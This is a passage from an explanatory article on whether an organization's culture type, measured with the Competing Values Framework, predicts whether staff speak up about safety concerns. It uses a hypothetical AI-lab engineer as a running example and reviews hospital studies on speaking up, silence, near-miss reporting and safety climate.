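# Does an AI Lab's Organizational Culture Predict Whether Staff Report Safety Concerns?

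## The four culture types and how reporting is measured

StatPearls, an online medical reference work, defines organizational culture as the beliefs and expectations that members of an organization share. Management researchers sort cultures into types, and safety researchers have tested whether a culture's type predicts what staff do when they notice something dangerous.

An engineer at an AI company might discover, two days before a model's release, that a safety test ran on an older version of the model. Nothing has gone wrong so far, and perhaps nothing will, but rerunning the test would take four days. The engineer can mention the problem to a teammate, tell a manager, file an internal report, write to a regulator, or stay silent. Finding out whether the company's type of culture, such as close-knit or target-driven, helps predict that choice requires measuring both culture and reporting.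 Both measurements have quirks that affect how far to trust any link between culture and reporting.

### The Competing Values Framework

Researchers, particularly in health, have widely used the Competing Values Framework, which places an organization's values on two axes. The framework began with *A Spatial Model of Effectiveness Criteria* (Quinn and Rohrbaugh, 1983), which asked organizational theorists and researchers to judge how similar the usual criteria for organizational effectiveness were to one another. Statistical analysis of their judgments ordered the criteria along three dimensions: control versus flexibility, internal versus external focus, and means versus ends. A second group's judgments produced nearly the same results. Because the study examined effectiveness in general and included no data from actual organizations, later studies have to establish any connection between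 the framework and safety.

The culture version keeps the first two dimensions. The first runs from flexibility, where people adapt and use their discretion, to stability, where they value predictable procedure. The second runs from focusing mainly on the organization's own members and internal processes to focusing mainly on customers and rivals. Combining the two dimensions gives four culture types.

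A clan culture is flexible and inward-looking. The workplace resembles an extended family, leaders act as mentors, and loyalty and trust hold people together. An adhocracy culture is flexible and outward-looking, and it values new ideas and risk-taking. A market culture combines control with an outward focus, and it concentrates on targets, output and beating the competition. A hierarchy culture combines control with an inward focus, and formal rules govern what people do. *The Competing Values Culture Assessment*, a questionnaire booklet by the framework's creators, Cameron and Quinn, warns that each type turns bad at the extreme: the clan becomes lax about results, the adhocracy chaotic, the market organization selfish and quarrelsome, and the hierarchy stagnant.

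Studies use a confusing number of names for these types.

| Type | Place on the axes | Other names in studies |
|---|---|---|
| Clan | Flexible, inward | Group, collaborative, human relations |
| Adhocracy | Flexible, outward | Developmental, entrepreneurial, creative, open systems |
| Market | Controlled, outward | Rational, production-oriented, competitive, rational goal |
| Hierarchy | Controlled, inward | Hierarchical, bureaucratic, internal process |

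Two of the alternative names are easy to misread. "Developmental" culture means adhocracy, although developing staff is a clan value, and "rational" culture means market culture, which doesn't imply that the others are irrational. There are also other schemes, such as the sociologist Ron Westrum's division of organizations into three types by how they handle information.

### From 100 points to a culture label

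The standard questionnaire has six questions, each with four descriptions of the organization, one per type. Respondents divide 100 points among the four according to how well each fits. On the first question, about the organization's dominant characteristics, our engineer might give 20 points to the description of a personal place like a family, 25 to the entrepreneurial one, 45 to the one about results and competitiveness, and 10 to the one about formal procedures. The engineer does the same for leadership, the management of employees, the "glue" that holds the organization together, its strategic emphases and its criteria of success. Adding the six clan scores and dividing by six gives the engineer's clan score, and the same sum yields the other three. Averaging over all respondents gives the organization's profile. (Respondents also fill in a second column for the culture they would like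 to have.)

The key for hand scoring at the end of the printed booklet gives the wrong names to three of the four columns. The wording of the items makes clear that the second description in each question is adhocracy, the third is market and the fourth is hierarchy.

A real case shows the arithmetic. UT Tyler's *Organizational Culture Assessment Instrument* (2018) gives the results for 430 faculty and staff of the University of Texas at Tyler. Their average answers about the present culture were these:

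| Question | Clan | Adhocracy | Market | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant characteristics | 30.24 | 14.72 | 25.54 | 29.51 |
| Leadership | 23.96 | 20.96 | 32.27 | 22.81 |
| Management of employees | 28.62 | 16.73 | 30.10 | 24.55 |
| Organizational glue | 24.07 | 19.14 | 27.90 | 28.89 |
| Strategic emphases | 20.34 | 23.12 | 30.20 | 26.34 |
| Criteria of success | 23.11 | 18.32 | 31.62 | 26.95 |
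| **Average** | **25.06** | **18.83** | **29.61** | **26.51** |

The six market scores add up to 177.63, an average of 29.61. This is the highest of the four averages, so the university's "dominant type" is market.

That label describes quite a mixed culture. If respondents had split their points evenly, every type would have scored 25, and the dominant type scored less than five points above that. The family-like description scored highest on the first question, and the description about formal rules scored highest on the fourth. The dominant type also differed between staff and faculty. Among the 244 staff, market led hierarchy by 31.30 to 25.67. Among the 186 faculty, hierarchy led market by about a quarter of a point, 27.61 to 27.38, so the faculty alone would be labeled a "hierarchy".

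Mixtures of this kind are normal. *Competing Values in Organizations*, a study of United States Air Force commands, found that operating units pursued all four sets of values. In *The associations between organizational culture, organizational structure and quality management*, Wagner, Mannion and colleagues (2014) say that every hospital in their European sample combines all four types but leans toward one. They classified each hospital by the type with the highest average score. The scores normally came from the chief executive, the chief medical officer and the highest-ranking nurse, with a board trustee filling in for a missing answer. These senior people may see the hospital's culture differently from the night shift, which is a problem if the aim is to explain what the night shift reports.

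A study that classifies organizations only by their dominant type loses information. It would put UT Tyler, at just under 30 market points, in the same category as a trading firm at 70. Studies that keep all four scores avoid this problem, but the scores are still relative because they must add up to a fixed total. Cameron and Quinn chose the fixed total to make respondents face the trade-offs between the types. An employee who finds both strong trust and strong rules at work cannot fully report both, because points given to one type leave fewer for the others. Van Eijnatten and colleagues warn that standard statistical analyses of such scores give biased results. According to StatPearls, evidence on whether the questionnaire measures what it should is mixed.

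### Speaking up, withholding and whistleblowing

Speaking up means telling a colleague, a manager or an internal channel about a safety concern. Withholding means having such a concern and deliberately not voicing it, so an engineer who says nothing about a faulty test because they never noticed it is not withholding.

*Safety voice concept clean-up* (Paul, Pilbeam and Smallwood, 2025) reviewed 86 empirical studies of "safety voice", the academic term for raising safety concerns, and found that a quarter of them did not define it. The rest disagreed about how much it covers. The range runs from a remark to a colleague, through a written report in an incident system, to whistleblowing, which is the disclosure of a concern outside the ordinary management line, often to a regulator or the public. An engineer who blows the whistle has usually seen other routes fail and takes a much higher personal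 risk than one who speaks up to a team lead. A culture that encourages people to speak up internally might make whistleblowing unnecessary, so a high number of whistleblowers does not show that people speak up freely.

Many responses also fall between speaking up and staying silent. The engineer might ask in a meeting whether everyone is happy with the test logs, and say nothing more. Some researchers call this muted voice, and Paul and colleagues note that it may be a sensible tactic in a steep hierarchy. Researchers disagree about whether silence is the opposite of voice, the low end of a single scale, or a separate behavior with its own causes.

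The Speaking Up about Patient Safety Questionnaire is widely used in hospitals. According to *Courageous leadership and nurses' speaking-up behavior*, staff answer separate sets of items about the previous four weeks, with three on how often they had safety concerns, four on how often they withheld them and four on how often they spoke up. Answers range from 1 (never) to 5 (more than ten times). The speaking-up score is the average of the four speaking-up items.

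The speaking-up score counts the occasions on which respondents remember speaking up. A nurse on a chaotic ward who notices twenty hazards and mentions eight therefore scores higher than a nurse on a calm ward who notices two and mentions both, even though the first nurse is less forthcoming. Comparing the speaking-up score with the scores for concerns and withholding helps, but many studies report only one of the three.

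*Adaptation and validation of a Korean version* describes a different kind of measure in the same questionnaire. Respondents read a short invented scene in which someone has skipped hand hygiene, then rate on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to speak up. Everyone judges the same hazard, which removes the problem of the chaotic ward. But respondents are predicting their own behavior, and they may well say they would speak up more often than they actually would.

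Of the studies in Paul and colleagues' review, 77 percent measured actual behavior and 15 percent measured only the intention to speak up. The word "actual" calls for some caution, because 30 of the 33 studies outside medicine used questionnaires that staff filled in once. Few studies observed behavior directly. One analyzed transcripts from 172 cockpit voice recorders, and in a few laboratory experiments, researchers staged a hazard and watched whether participants objected.

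Studies are usually vague about the hazard as well. The most popular scale includes items such as "I make suggestions about how safety can be improved", which could refer to a loose handrail or a failing reactor. Paul and colleagues could identify the type of hazard in only 23 of the studies. In 22 of those it was an active failure, an error with immediate and visible consequences. The other dealt with a latent condition, a flaw in the system that can go unnoticed for years. The engineer's faulty test is closer to a latent condition if the release pipeline routinely allows such mix-ups.

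### Near-miss reporting

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The test on the wrong model is one, provided that nothing bad follows from it. Organizations in aviation, health care and elsewhere keep databases in which staff log such events, and the number of entries is the most obvious measure of near-miss reporting. A log entry is a record of behavior, which makes it more solid than an opinion about reporting. It is still hard to interpret, because the count depends on two things at once:

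reports = near misses that staff notice × reporting propensity

Reporting propensity is the probability that someone who notices an event reports it. Suppose staff at one company notice 200 near misses in a year and report 10 percent of them, while staff at another notice 50 and report 60 percent. The first company logs 20 reports and the second logs 30, so the first looks safer even though its staff noticed four times as many near misses. A researcher needs an independent count of events, such as one from observers or automatic records, to separate how often events happen from how often staff report them, and few organizations have one.

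Many researchers instead survey staff, asking how often people report such events or how likely they would be to report one themselves. These estimates and intentions may match the log closely or hardly at all, so it matters whether "reporting" in a study means logged reports or survey answers. Formal reporting is also the less studied way of raising a concern. In Paul and colleagues' review, 78 percent of the studies looked only at spoken communication.

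### Safety climate and psychological safety

Safety climate is the shared perception among staff of how much their organization values safety. Researchers measure it by asking staff how far they agree with statements such as "managers here would delay a job for safety reasons", then averaging the answers across a team or the whole organization. The score measures opinion, which may be well informed because staff see where their managers cut corners, but a high score doesn't show that anyone has reported a concern.

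Safety climate and culture are different measurements in the research on culture types, though some authors use the words interchangeably. Culture in the Competing Values sense concerns an organization's general values, and none of the 24 descriptions in Cameron and Quinn's questionnaire mentions safety, hazards or mistakes. A market culture could in principle have an excellent safety climate if its managers made safety one of the targets that people compete to hit.

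Psychological safety is the narrower, more personal belief that one can raise a problem or admit an error without punishment or humiliation. The engineer may think the company takes safety seriously and still dread telling this particular manager, two days before the release, that the test has to run again. *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation* lists the hospital questionnaire's five items on psychological safety, three on whether the workplace encourages people to speak and three on resignation, all rated on a seven-point scale of agreement. These items record opinions, unlike the questionnaire's four-week counts.

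The wording of the culture questionnaire builds in some correlation between clan scores and psychological safety. One of its clan descriptions credits the organization with "high trust, openness, and participation", which is close to a description of psychological safety. The market descriptions, with their "aggressiveness and winning", are less flattering. Respondents at UT Tyler gave their ideal culture 40 clan points and 17 market points, which suggests that people do not read the four descriptions as neutral alternatives. A contented employee may rate the employer highly on both clan culture and psychological safety even if the two answers have little to do with each other. This is an example of common-method bias, in which a correlation looks larger than it should because the same people answered both sets of questions in the same survey.

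### Two statistics

A correlation coefficient (*r*) runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measurements rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Its square gives the share of the variation in one measurement that goes along with the other, so a correlation of 0.3 leaves 91 percent of the variation unaccounted for. Neither number shows whether the culture produced the reporting, the reporting shaped the culture, or good management produced both.

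Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent the answers to a single scale's items are with one another, normally on a range from 0 to 1. Wagner and colleagues call values from 0.72 to 0.82 satisfactory and one of 0.48 low. The hospital questionnaire's original values were 0.73 for concerns, 0.76 for withholding and 0.85 for speaking up. A low alpha is a reason to distrust a scale, but a high alpha doesn't by itself show that the scale measures what its name says. Five versions of a question about whether people like their boss would also produce consistent answers, even if researchers named the scale after something else.

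## How culture affects the decision to speak up

Two days before a release, an engineer might find out that a safety test ran on an older version of the model. Before reporting it, they have to recognize that this is a problem, judge how risky it is, guess how managers will respond, and guess whether speaking up will hurt their own position. Culture can affect each of these steps, though not always in the same direction.

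### From noticing to speaking

To notice the problem, the engineer has to read the version number in the test log and also regard the mismatch as a problem. Schwappach and Richard (2018), in *Speak up-related climate and its association with healthcare workers' speaking up*, point out that once an unsafe act is routine and everyone accepts it, staff may no longer recognize it as something to raise. For example, if half of a company's tests run on slightly old versions, one more looks normal to the engineer.

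The engineer then judges how likely the newer model is to behave differently and how much damage that could do. *Trade-offs between voice and silence* (Schwappach and Gehring, 2014) interviewed 32 doctors and nurses from seven oncology units and found that preventing serious harm to a patient was a strong motive for speaking up. The decision also depends heavily on the details of the situation. *Silence That Can Be Dangerous* (Schwappach and Gehring, 2014) asked 1,013 oncology nurses and doctors to rate invented scenes in which a coworker makes an error or breaks a rule. Between 74 and 96 percent would speak up to a supervisor who failed to check a prescription, depending on the circumstances. Respondents without a managerial role found the decision harder and less comfortable.

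Staff must still guess whether anyone with the power to delay the release would listen, and what happens to people who ask for a delay. Experience shapes both guesses. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a literature review by Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014), reports that health workers who know of a problem often either say nothing or speak up and get ignored.

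The last three steps fit into a simple inequality. A person who has noticed a hazard speaks up if

chance of being heard × harm averted > chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation

"Being heard" means someone acts on the concern. "Retaliation" covers anything from dismissal to a week of cold looks. The harm averted is weighted by how much the employee cares about it and is already discounted for the chance that the hazard is a false alarm.

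Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the old test missed a real flaw, and rates the damage from such a flaw at 500, so the expected harm is 50. With a 30 percent chance that managers will rerun the test, the left side is 15. With a 20 percent chance of retaliation, which the engineer rates as a harm of 60, the right side is 12, so the engineer speaks up. If the chance of being heard drops to 20 percent, the left side falls to 10 and the engineer stays silent, even though the risk of retaliation hasn't changed. If instead the chance of retaliation rises to 30 percent, the right side rises to 18 and the engineer also stays silent. An outsider sees the same silence in both cases, but the first comes from futility and the second from fear, and promising not to punish anyone would help only with fear.

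Nobody does this multiplication in their head. The inequality also leaves out the guilt of having kept quiet and the drawbacks of speaking up other than retaliation, such as the four days of extra work the engineer may be creating for the whole team.

### What each culture type should change

The descriptions of the four culture types suggest which terms each of them should move. These are predictions from the framework, not findings.

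| Culture type | Should encourage speaking up | Should discourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Clan | Trust lowers the chance of retaliation; participation raises the chance of being heard | Falling out with close colleagues costs more |
| Adhocracy | Interest in new ideas raises the chance of being heard | Comfort with risk lowers the estimate of harm |
| Market | Managers listen if safety is one of the targets | Managers resist concerns that endanger other targets; competition makes a damaged reputation more costly |
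| Hierarchy | Written rules make deviations easier to notice and give concerns a formal route | Those at the bottom expect superiors to decide without them, and contradicting a superior is riskier |

The clearest prediction is that staff should be less afraid to report concerns in a clan culture than in a hierarchy, because clans emphasize trust and hierarchies emphasize rank. For a market culture, the prediction depends on whether safety is one of the targets. The model gives no clear prediction for an adhocracy.

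### The case against clans

A workplace that resembles a family also gives people more to lose. Suppose the engineer moves to a close-knit company, where the chance of retaliation is 10 percent instead of 20. But the engineer's friends all work there, so falling out with them would mean a loss of 160 instead of 60. The right side of the inequality rises from 12 to 16, so the engineer stays silent, even though the company is more trusting. Loyalty can also lower the left side. If a friend with a good record ran the test, the engineer may assume they had a reason for using the older version, which makes the risk look smaller.

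Researchers call silence for the benefit of colleagues or the organization "prosocial silence". In a survey of Chinese clinical nurses, its items averaged 2.73, higher than those for the other kinds of silence. *The Mediating Role of Organizational Silence*, which reports the survey, suggests that nurses keep quiet about poor workflows or shortages to avoid embarrassing colleagues and upsetting the harmony of the ward, though the scores alone don't show the reason. Ukom's *Safe patient care requires an open climate for speaking up*, a Norwegian investigation report on health care, lists fear of retaliation and confusion about loyalty versus freedom of expression among the things that undermine speaking up.

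Neither source shows that clans silence more people than other cultures do, because neither sorts workplaces by culture type. The wish for harmony also appears outside clans, even in operating rooms, which are very hierarchical. *Silence, power and communication in the operating room* cites research in which nurses describe themselves as "keepers of the peace" who maintain calm so that the surgeon can concentrate.

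The objection is probably strongest when the concern is about a particular colleague's work. Reporting a flaw in a release pipeline that nobody feels they own threatens no friendships, so a clan's trust should help with little downside. Loyalty might also lead people to raise concerns internally rather than blow the whistle. To test this, a study would have to record both the type of culture and the target of the concern.

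### Futility and fear

Speaking up and silence have somewhat different predictors, which we wouldn't expect if people simply weighed one side of the inequality against the other. In *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) found that perceived impact, the belief that one can make a difference, is more closely related to speaking up, while psychological safety is more closely related to silence. They replicated these findings in a six-month panel study. *When is silence golden*, a meta-analysis of 168 samples with 63,134 employees, similarly found that psychological safety accounted for a large part of the explained variation in silence, and factors such as autonomy for a large part of the explained variation in speaking up. A company that only makes its staff less afraid may therefore see less withholding without hearing many more concerns.

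Hierarchy seems to discourage speaking up largely by making it feel pointless. Lee and Lee (2024), in *Effects of Hierarchical Unit Culture and Power Distance Orientation on Nurses' Silence*, surveyed 730 nurses in 88 units of 34 South Korean hospitals. They averaged the nurses' ratings of hierarchy within each unit to measure the unit's culture rather than one nurse's view of it. Nurses in more hierarchical units were more likely to think that speaking up was pointless, and nurses who thought so reported more silence. Once Lee and Lee accounted for this sense of futility, hierarchy was no longer associated with silence.

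The effect is small, however. A unit that scored one point higher on the five-point hierarchy scale had silence scores 0.22 points higher, but units differed little in hierarchy, with a standard deviation of only 0.22 points. A unit one standard deviation above average, which is more hierarchical than roughly five units in six, would therefore have silence scores about 0.05 points higher (0.22 × 0.22). By comparison, individual nurses' silence scores had a standard deviation of 0.61. The simple correlation between a unit's hierarchy and a nurse's silence was 0.09, so hierarchy alone accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in silence. Silence correlated more strongly with futility (0.42) and with power distance orientation (0.30), a trait of the nurse rather than the unit that describes how readily a person accepts unequal power.

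Nurses who thought hospital management supported patient safety reported less silence, and Lee and Lee conclude that such support can make up for a sense that speaking up is futile. But the interaction between support and futility in their estimates was positive, which means that support made less difference to silence the more futile a nurse thought speaking up was. Visible commitment from management may therefore do little for staff who already see no point in speaking up.

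Among the 390 Chinese nurses surveyed in *Exploring the nexus between organizational silence and hospital magnetism*, futility was also a more common reason for silence than fear. The nurses scored higher on acquiescent silence (keeping quiet because they expect no change) than on defensive silence (keeping quiet because they fear punishment). The questionnaire didn't measure prosocial silence, in which people keep quiet out of loyalty, so the result doesn't contradict the high prosocial scores in the other Chinese survey.

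### Trust in top management

The expected advantage of clan cultures over hierarchies is less fear of speaking up, and the largest study of the question supports this. In *Impact of organizational culture on employee psychological safety perception*, Dheer, Terpstra-Tong and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from 2,451 employees in 18 societies and found significantly higher psychological safety in organizations that emphasized a clan culture than in those that emphasized a hierarchy culture.

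The mediator was trust in top management, which makes sense for a decision like the engineer's. A friendly team lead can promise not to be angry, but people much higher up usually decide whether a release is delayed and whose career suffers for it. Someone who believes those people will act fairly has less reason to expect retaliation. SIOP's *The Bridge*, a research review from a society of industrial and organizational psychologists, likewise explains that trust and psychological safety help people speak up by reducing the perceived risk.

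Market (results-driven) and adhocracy (inventive) cultures had no significant direct effect on psychological safety, according to a summary of the paper, Starling Insights' *Culture, Trust, and Psychological Safety* (2026). The direct effect excludes any effect that operates through trust, so a market culture could still raise or lower psychological safety by raising or lowering trust. A non-significant result also doesn't establish that the direct effect is zero. Still, the finding doesn't support the common assumption that results-driven companies make staff afraid to speak up, or the hope that inventive companies make them more willing to.

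The link between trust in top management and psychological safety was also stronger in countries with better governance. That seems reasonable, since trusting top managers is less risky where courts and regulators would restrain those who broke that trust. A result averaged over 18 societies may therefore be too high for some countries and too low for others. These results all measure psychological safety, so they don't show whether people in clan cultures raised more concerns.

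### Rules and commitment

Hierarchy cultures combine rules with rank, and the two may have different effects. In *Speaking up about patient safety concerns*, Alingh, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2018) distinguished two ways that ward managers in Dutch hospitals handle safety. Managers who use control-based safety management stress safety rules, check whether people follow them and give feedback. Those who use commitment-based safety management set an example, show determination and invite staff to take part in improvements. These are individual management styles, not culture types, but control resembles the rule-bound side of a hierarchy, and commitment resembles a clan.

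The researchers invited everyone on 334 wards in 17 hospitals and kept the wards where the manager and at least five nurses gave usable answers. That left 980 nurses and 93 managers. The nurses rated their manager's style, their ward's psychological safety, its "climate for safety" (how seriously the ward takes patient safety) and their own willingness to speak up.

Nurses whose managers enforced rules tended to think that the ward took safety seriously, while nurses whose managers led by example tended to feel safer taking personal risks. Control-based management was strongly associated with the climate for safety (a standardized coefficient of 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rise in step), and commitment-based management added almost nothing (0.05). Psychological safety was associated with commitment-based management (0.36), but its association with control-based management was not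 significant (0.18). Alingh and colleagues had expected control to damage psychological safety by creating mistrust, but found no sign of that. When commitment was left out of the model, control was even associated with higher psychological safety.

Psychological safety predicted willingness to speak up (B = 0.24, p < 0.05), but the climate for safety did not. Alingh and colleagues conclude that commitment-based management is the more valuable style for encouraging people to speak up, because it works through psychological safety.

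The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Neither style predicted speaking up directly. The ward-level correlation with speaking up was slightly higher for control (0.20), the style that supposedly doesn't matter, than for commitment (0.17), though neither was significant. Two tests examined whether commitment increases speaking up through psychological safety. One missed the usual significance threshold (p < 0.1), and the other gave a 95 percent interval of 0.0003 to 0.0295, with the lower end barely above zero. The effect is also small. Wards had a standard deviation of 0.23 on psychological safety, so a ward one standard deviation above average on that measure would score about 0.06 points higher on a five-point scale of speaking up, close to the figure for hierarchy in Korea.

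Managers rated themselves higher than their nurses rated them on both management styles, and the two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated (0.30 for control and 0.18 for commitment). The managers' self-ratings were also almost unrelated to what the nurses reported about psychological safety and speaking up. A safety lead who asks executives to describe their company's culture is therefore likely to get a flattering and rather uninformative answer.

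The speaking-up scale measured attitudes, such as whether nurses feel free to question those with more authority. Only 22 percent of the invited nurses answered the survey, and those who don't speak up seem likely to have skipped it.

### Three groups of Korean nurses

The studies so far cover one or two culture types at a time or stop at psychological safety. Lee and Kwon (2024), in *Cluster of Speaking-Up Behavior in Clinical Nurses*, measured all four types along with nurses' self-reported behavior. In March 2024, 597 nurses in South Korea completed an online survey. Questions from the Speaking Up about Patient Safety Questionnaire asked how often in the past four weeks they had had safety concerns, withheld them or spoken up. Another 20 items, based on the Competing Values Framework, asked about culture. The nurses rated each culture type separately instead of dividing 100 points among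 the four, so a nurse could score the ward high on both collaboration and hierarchy.

Lee and Kwon used cluster analysis to sort the nurses into three groups, each made up of people with similar scores on the three behaviors. The number of groups was partly a judgment call, because one statistical index supported three and another pointed to more. Lee and Kwon only number the groups; the names in this table are shorthand for how the nurses answered.

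| Average score | Worried (208 nurses) | Outspoken (221) | Quiet (168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns | 3.46 | 2.49 | 2.17 |
| Withholding | 2.91 | 1.34 | 1.74 |
| Speaking up | 3.32 | 3.97 | 2.24 |
| Collaborative culture (clan) | 2.78 | 3.40 | 3.09 |
| Creative culture (adhocracy) | 2.67 | 3.14 | 2.83 |
| Hierarchical culture | 3.36 | 3.53 | 3.56 |
| Competitive culture (market) | 2.84 | 2.92 | 2.82 |
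| Teamwork climate | 2.85 | 3.51 | 3.25 |
| Working conditions | 2.68 | 3.13 | 2.97 |

The first three rows differ because the method looks for groups that differ on them. The interesting rows are the ones below.

Outspoken nurses rated their workplace culture as more collaborative (3.40) than quiet nurses (3.09) or worried nurses (2.78) did. The 0.62-point gap between the outspoken and worried groups is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. At first sight, this suggests that nurses are more likely to speak up in collaborative, or "clan", cultures.

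However, the groups with a more collaborative culture didn't consistently speak up more. The worried nurses spoke up much more often than the quiet ones (3.32 against 2.24), yet rated their workplace as less collaborative. Across all three groups, those with a more collaborative culture did withhold less. This fits the finding by Sherf and colleagues that psychological safety is more closely related to silence than to voice. It also fits the simpler explanation that nurses on chaotic wards have more concerns, so they both raise and withhold more, and they think less of their workplace. The worried group had the worst working conditions of the three.

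Lee and Kwon consider the quiet nurses the most vulnerable group because they scored lowest on both concerns and speaking up. That may be right if these nurses fail to notice hazards. But they also withheld little, as nurses on calm wards with little to report would. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

The results for hierarchy fit the model least well. The outspoken nurses scored their workplace at 3.53 for hierarchy, practically the same as the quiet nurses at 3.56, and the worried nurses, who withheld the most, gave the lowest score, 3.36. Lee and Kwon suggest that the worried nurses were younger and less sensitive to hierarchy. They did have less experience, an average of 7.8 years against 11.9 for the outspoken nurses, but the comparison of culture scores had already adjusted for experience, so that explanation is weak. Perhaps clear rules and procedures keep a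 ward orderly and give nurses fewer reasons for concern, a possibility that the table of predictions leaves out. At least among these nurses, people who speak up don't necessarily see their workplace as less hierarchical.

Competitive culture did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.276), but this is weak evidence that it makes no difference, because the scale was unreliable (Cronbach's alpha = 0.50). With better measurement, the result would matter a great deal for AI companies. If the items measure a single thing, an alpha of 0.50 shrinks a true difference to about 71 percent of its size (the square root of 0.50). The largest gap between groups was 0.10 points, or 0.16 standard deviations. Correcting for the noise would raise it to about 0.23 standard deviations, still far below the gap for collaborative culture. But a low alpha may also mean that the items measure several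 different things, in which case no correction helps.

Results from Korean wards may not carry over to other countries. *Heeding the voices of nurses*, a meta-analysis of 34 studies with 13,394 nurses from three countries, found relatively high levels of silence in China and Korea and attributes this partly to traditional cultural norms.

### Perceptions of culture and differences between organizations

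Lee and Kwon recruited nurses individually through a notice on a nursing website, so each culture score is one nurse's opinion of one workplace. Two nurses from the same ward could have ended up in different groups. A nurse who gets on well with colleagues may call the ward collaborative and feel free to speak up, while a nurse on the same ward whom colleagues ignore may do neither. Nurses may also call a ward collaborative because their last complaint went well, which would reverse the causal order. Common-method bias is another risk, as in most of these surveys.

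To find out whether organizations differ, researchers need several respondents from each one. They can then calculate the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in people's answers that lies between groups rather than within them. For hospital wards, it would be 1 if wards differed but everyone on the same ward spoke up equally often, and 0 if all wards were alike on average.

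In hospitals, where people work explains very little of the variation in whether they speak up. Schwappach and Richard surveyed 979 nurses and doctors at nine Swiss hospital sites. The site accounted for 1.6 percent of the variation in frequently speaking up and 0.1 percent of the variation in frequently withholding concerns. They suspected that the differences lie between wards, which they could not identify. But when Alingh and colleagues compared wards, they found that the ward accounted for only 4 percent of the variation in speaking up, and Lee and Lee found that the hospital unit accounted for 1 percent of the variation in silence. Differences between wards include differences in culture, so a ward's culture can hardly explain more of the variation between individuals than these percentages.

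In the Swiss data, individual perceptions mattered much more than the averages for hospital sites, which added nothing once Schwappach and Richard accounted for those perceptions. Staff rated their resignation, the sense that speaking up is futile, on a seven-point scale, and each extra point was associated with 49 percent higher odds of frequently withholding concerns. Each extra point for an encouraging environment was associated with 25 percent higher odds of speaking up frequently. Senior and chief doctors had 72 percent lower odds of frequently withholding concerns than nurses in training.

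Contrary to expectation, Schwappach and Richard found that each extra point of psychological safety was associated with 22 percent lower odds of frequent speaking up. They suggest that people in a safe team mention concerns so casually that they don't remember it as speaking up, whereas people remember a tense confrontation. If this explanation is right, counts of speaking up will make the best teams look worse than they are.

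Organizations may matter more than the small differences between hospitals suggest. Hospitals in one country train their staff in similar ways and answer to the same regulators, and two AI companies may well be less alike than two Swiss hospitals. Random error in people's answers also counts as variation between individuals, which makes the share of variation between organizations look smaller than it is. Only 37 percent of the invited Swiss staff took part. Still, three studies in three countries found that share to be 4 percent or less, so a culture label for a whole organization is a poor guide to whether a given employee will speak up.

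### Has speaking up become more common?

More than 3,500 American clinicians and health administrators took part in "Silence Kills 2.0", an April 2026 survey that repeated one from 2005. *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026), a press release from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, reports that 32 percent of respondents said they speak up when they see colleagues do something potentially harmful, up from 10 percent in 2005. The figures were higher for particular problems. Among those who witnessed broken rules, 47 percent confronted the person directly and fully expressed their concerns, as did 53 percent of those who witnessed mistakes.

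The survey's measure is strict, because it doesn't count employees as speaking up if they tell a manager instead of the colleague. *The Silent Treatment*, by Maxfield, Grenny and colleagues, shows how much this matters. In the 2010 survey it reports, by the same sponsors, 31 percent of nurses had shared their full concerns with the colleague whose shortcuts were most dangerous, but 41 percent had spoken to their manager about that person.

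In the 2010 survey, 21 to 31 percent of nurses already spoke up, depending on the problem, so most of the rise since 2005 may have happened in the first five years. The rise may also come partly from differences in who answered. The 2005 survey drew nurses at random from 13 hospitals, while the 2010 survey invited members of two nursing associations by email, and 87 percent of its respondents worked in operating rooms, intensive care and similar units. The researchers did find an increase when they compared only critical-care and surgical nurses, and they think hospitals' efforts to build a culture of safety may explain it. That explanation is a guess, because neither survey sorted hospitals by culture type. Crucial Learning, the other sponsor, sells training in difficult conversations, so it has a commercial interest in showing that silence is a problem and that training can fix it.

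The 2010 survey also shows that nurses had some reason to feel that speaking up was futile. When a checklist or warning system had alerted them to a problem, 58 percent had at some point found it unsafe to speak up or been unable to get anyone to listen. Telling a manager might not have helped, because only 41 percent of the nurse managers had themselves spoken to the person whose shortcuts put patients in the most danger.

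## Culture type and safety climate in hospitals

Few studies of speaking up have compared all four culture types. More research links culture to safety climate, the staff's shared perception of how much the organization values safety, because hospital researchers have often surveyed the same workforce about both. In American hospitals, staff who describe their workplace as a clan tend to rate its safety climate higher, and staff who describe it as a hierarchy tend to rate it lower. Some of that pattern is probably due to how the surveys work.

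### Three American surveys

*Identifying Organizational Cultures that Promote Patient Safety* (Singer et al., 2009) studied 92 US hospitals. The researchers approached every senior manager and physician and a tenth of the other staff. Between March 2004 and May 2005, they sent a safety climate survey to 18,361 people and a culture survey to a random subsample of 5,894.

Hospitals with more clan culture had a better safety climate, and those with more hierarchy had a worse one. A mix of culture types with an emphasis on clan seemed best. Adding culture to a statistical model with only control variables improved the model's fit more than threefold. This relative figure doesn't show how much culture explains, since a threefold increase could be from 2 to 6 percent or from 20 to 60 percent.

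*Relationship of Hospital Organizational Culture to Patient Safety Climate* (Hartmann, Meterko and colleagues, 2009) used the same two questionnaires in 30 hospitals of the Veterans Health Administration (VA), the US government's health system for former soldiers. The 4,625 staff who answered were half of those approached. Clan culture was again associated with a better safety climate, and hierarchy with a worse one. Adhocracy, the inventive and risk-taking type, was also associated with a better climate.

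The result for adhocracy may partly reflect a reform at the VA. Mohr, Meterko and colleagues report in *Organizational Culture and Hospital Performance in VA* that the VA was trying to replace a bureaucratic culture with one that emphasized entrepreneurship and teamwork. Staff who thought the reform was going well at their hospital might have rated the hospital highly on entrepreneurship, teamwork and safety. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Singer coauthored the VA paper.

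The third survey covered intensive care units run by HCA, a large for-profit hospital chain, in the winter of 2005–06. About 43 percent of the staff responded. The analysis included 1,406 people, two-thirds of them nurses, from 64 units in 40 hospitals. Respondents filled in a culture questionnaire and two safety surveys. One was the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, whose 30 items cover teamwork, safety, job satisfaction, opinions of management, working conditions and awareness of stress. The other was a ten-item safety climate survey adapted from aviation.

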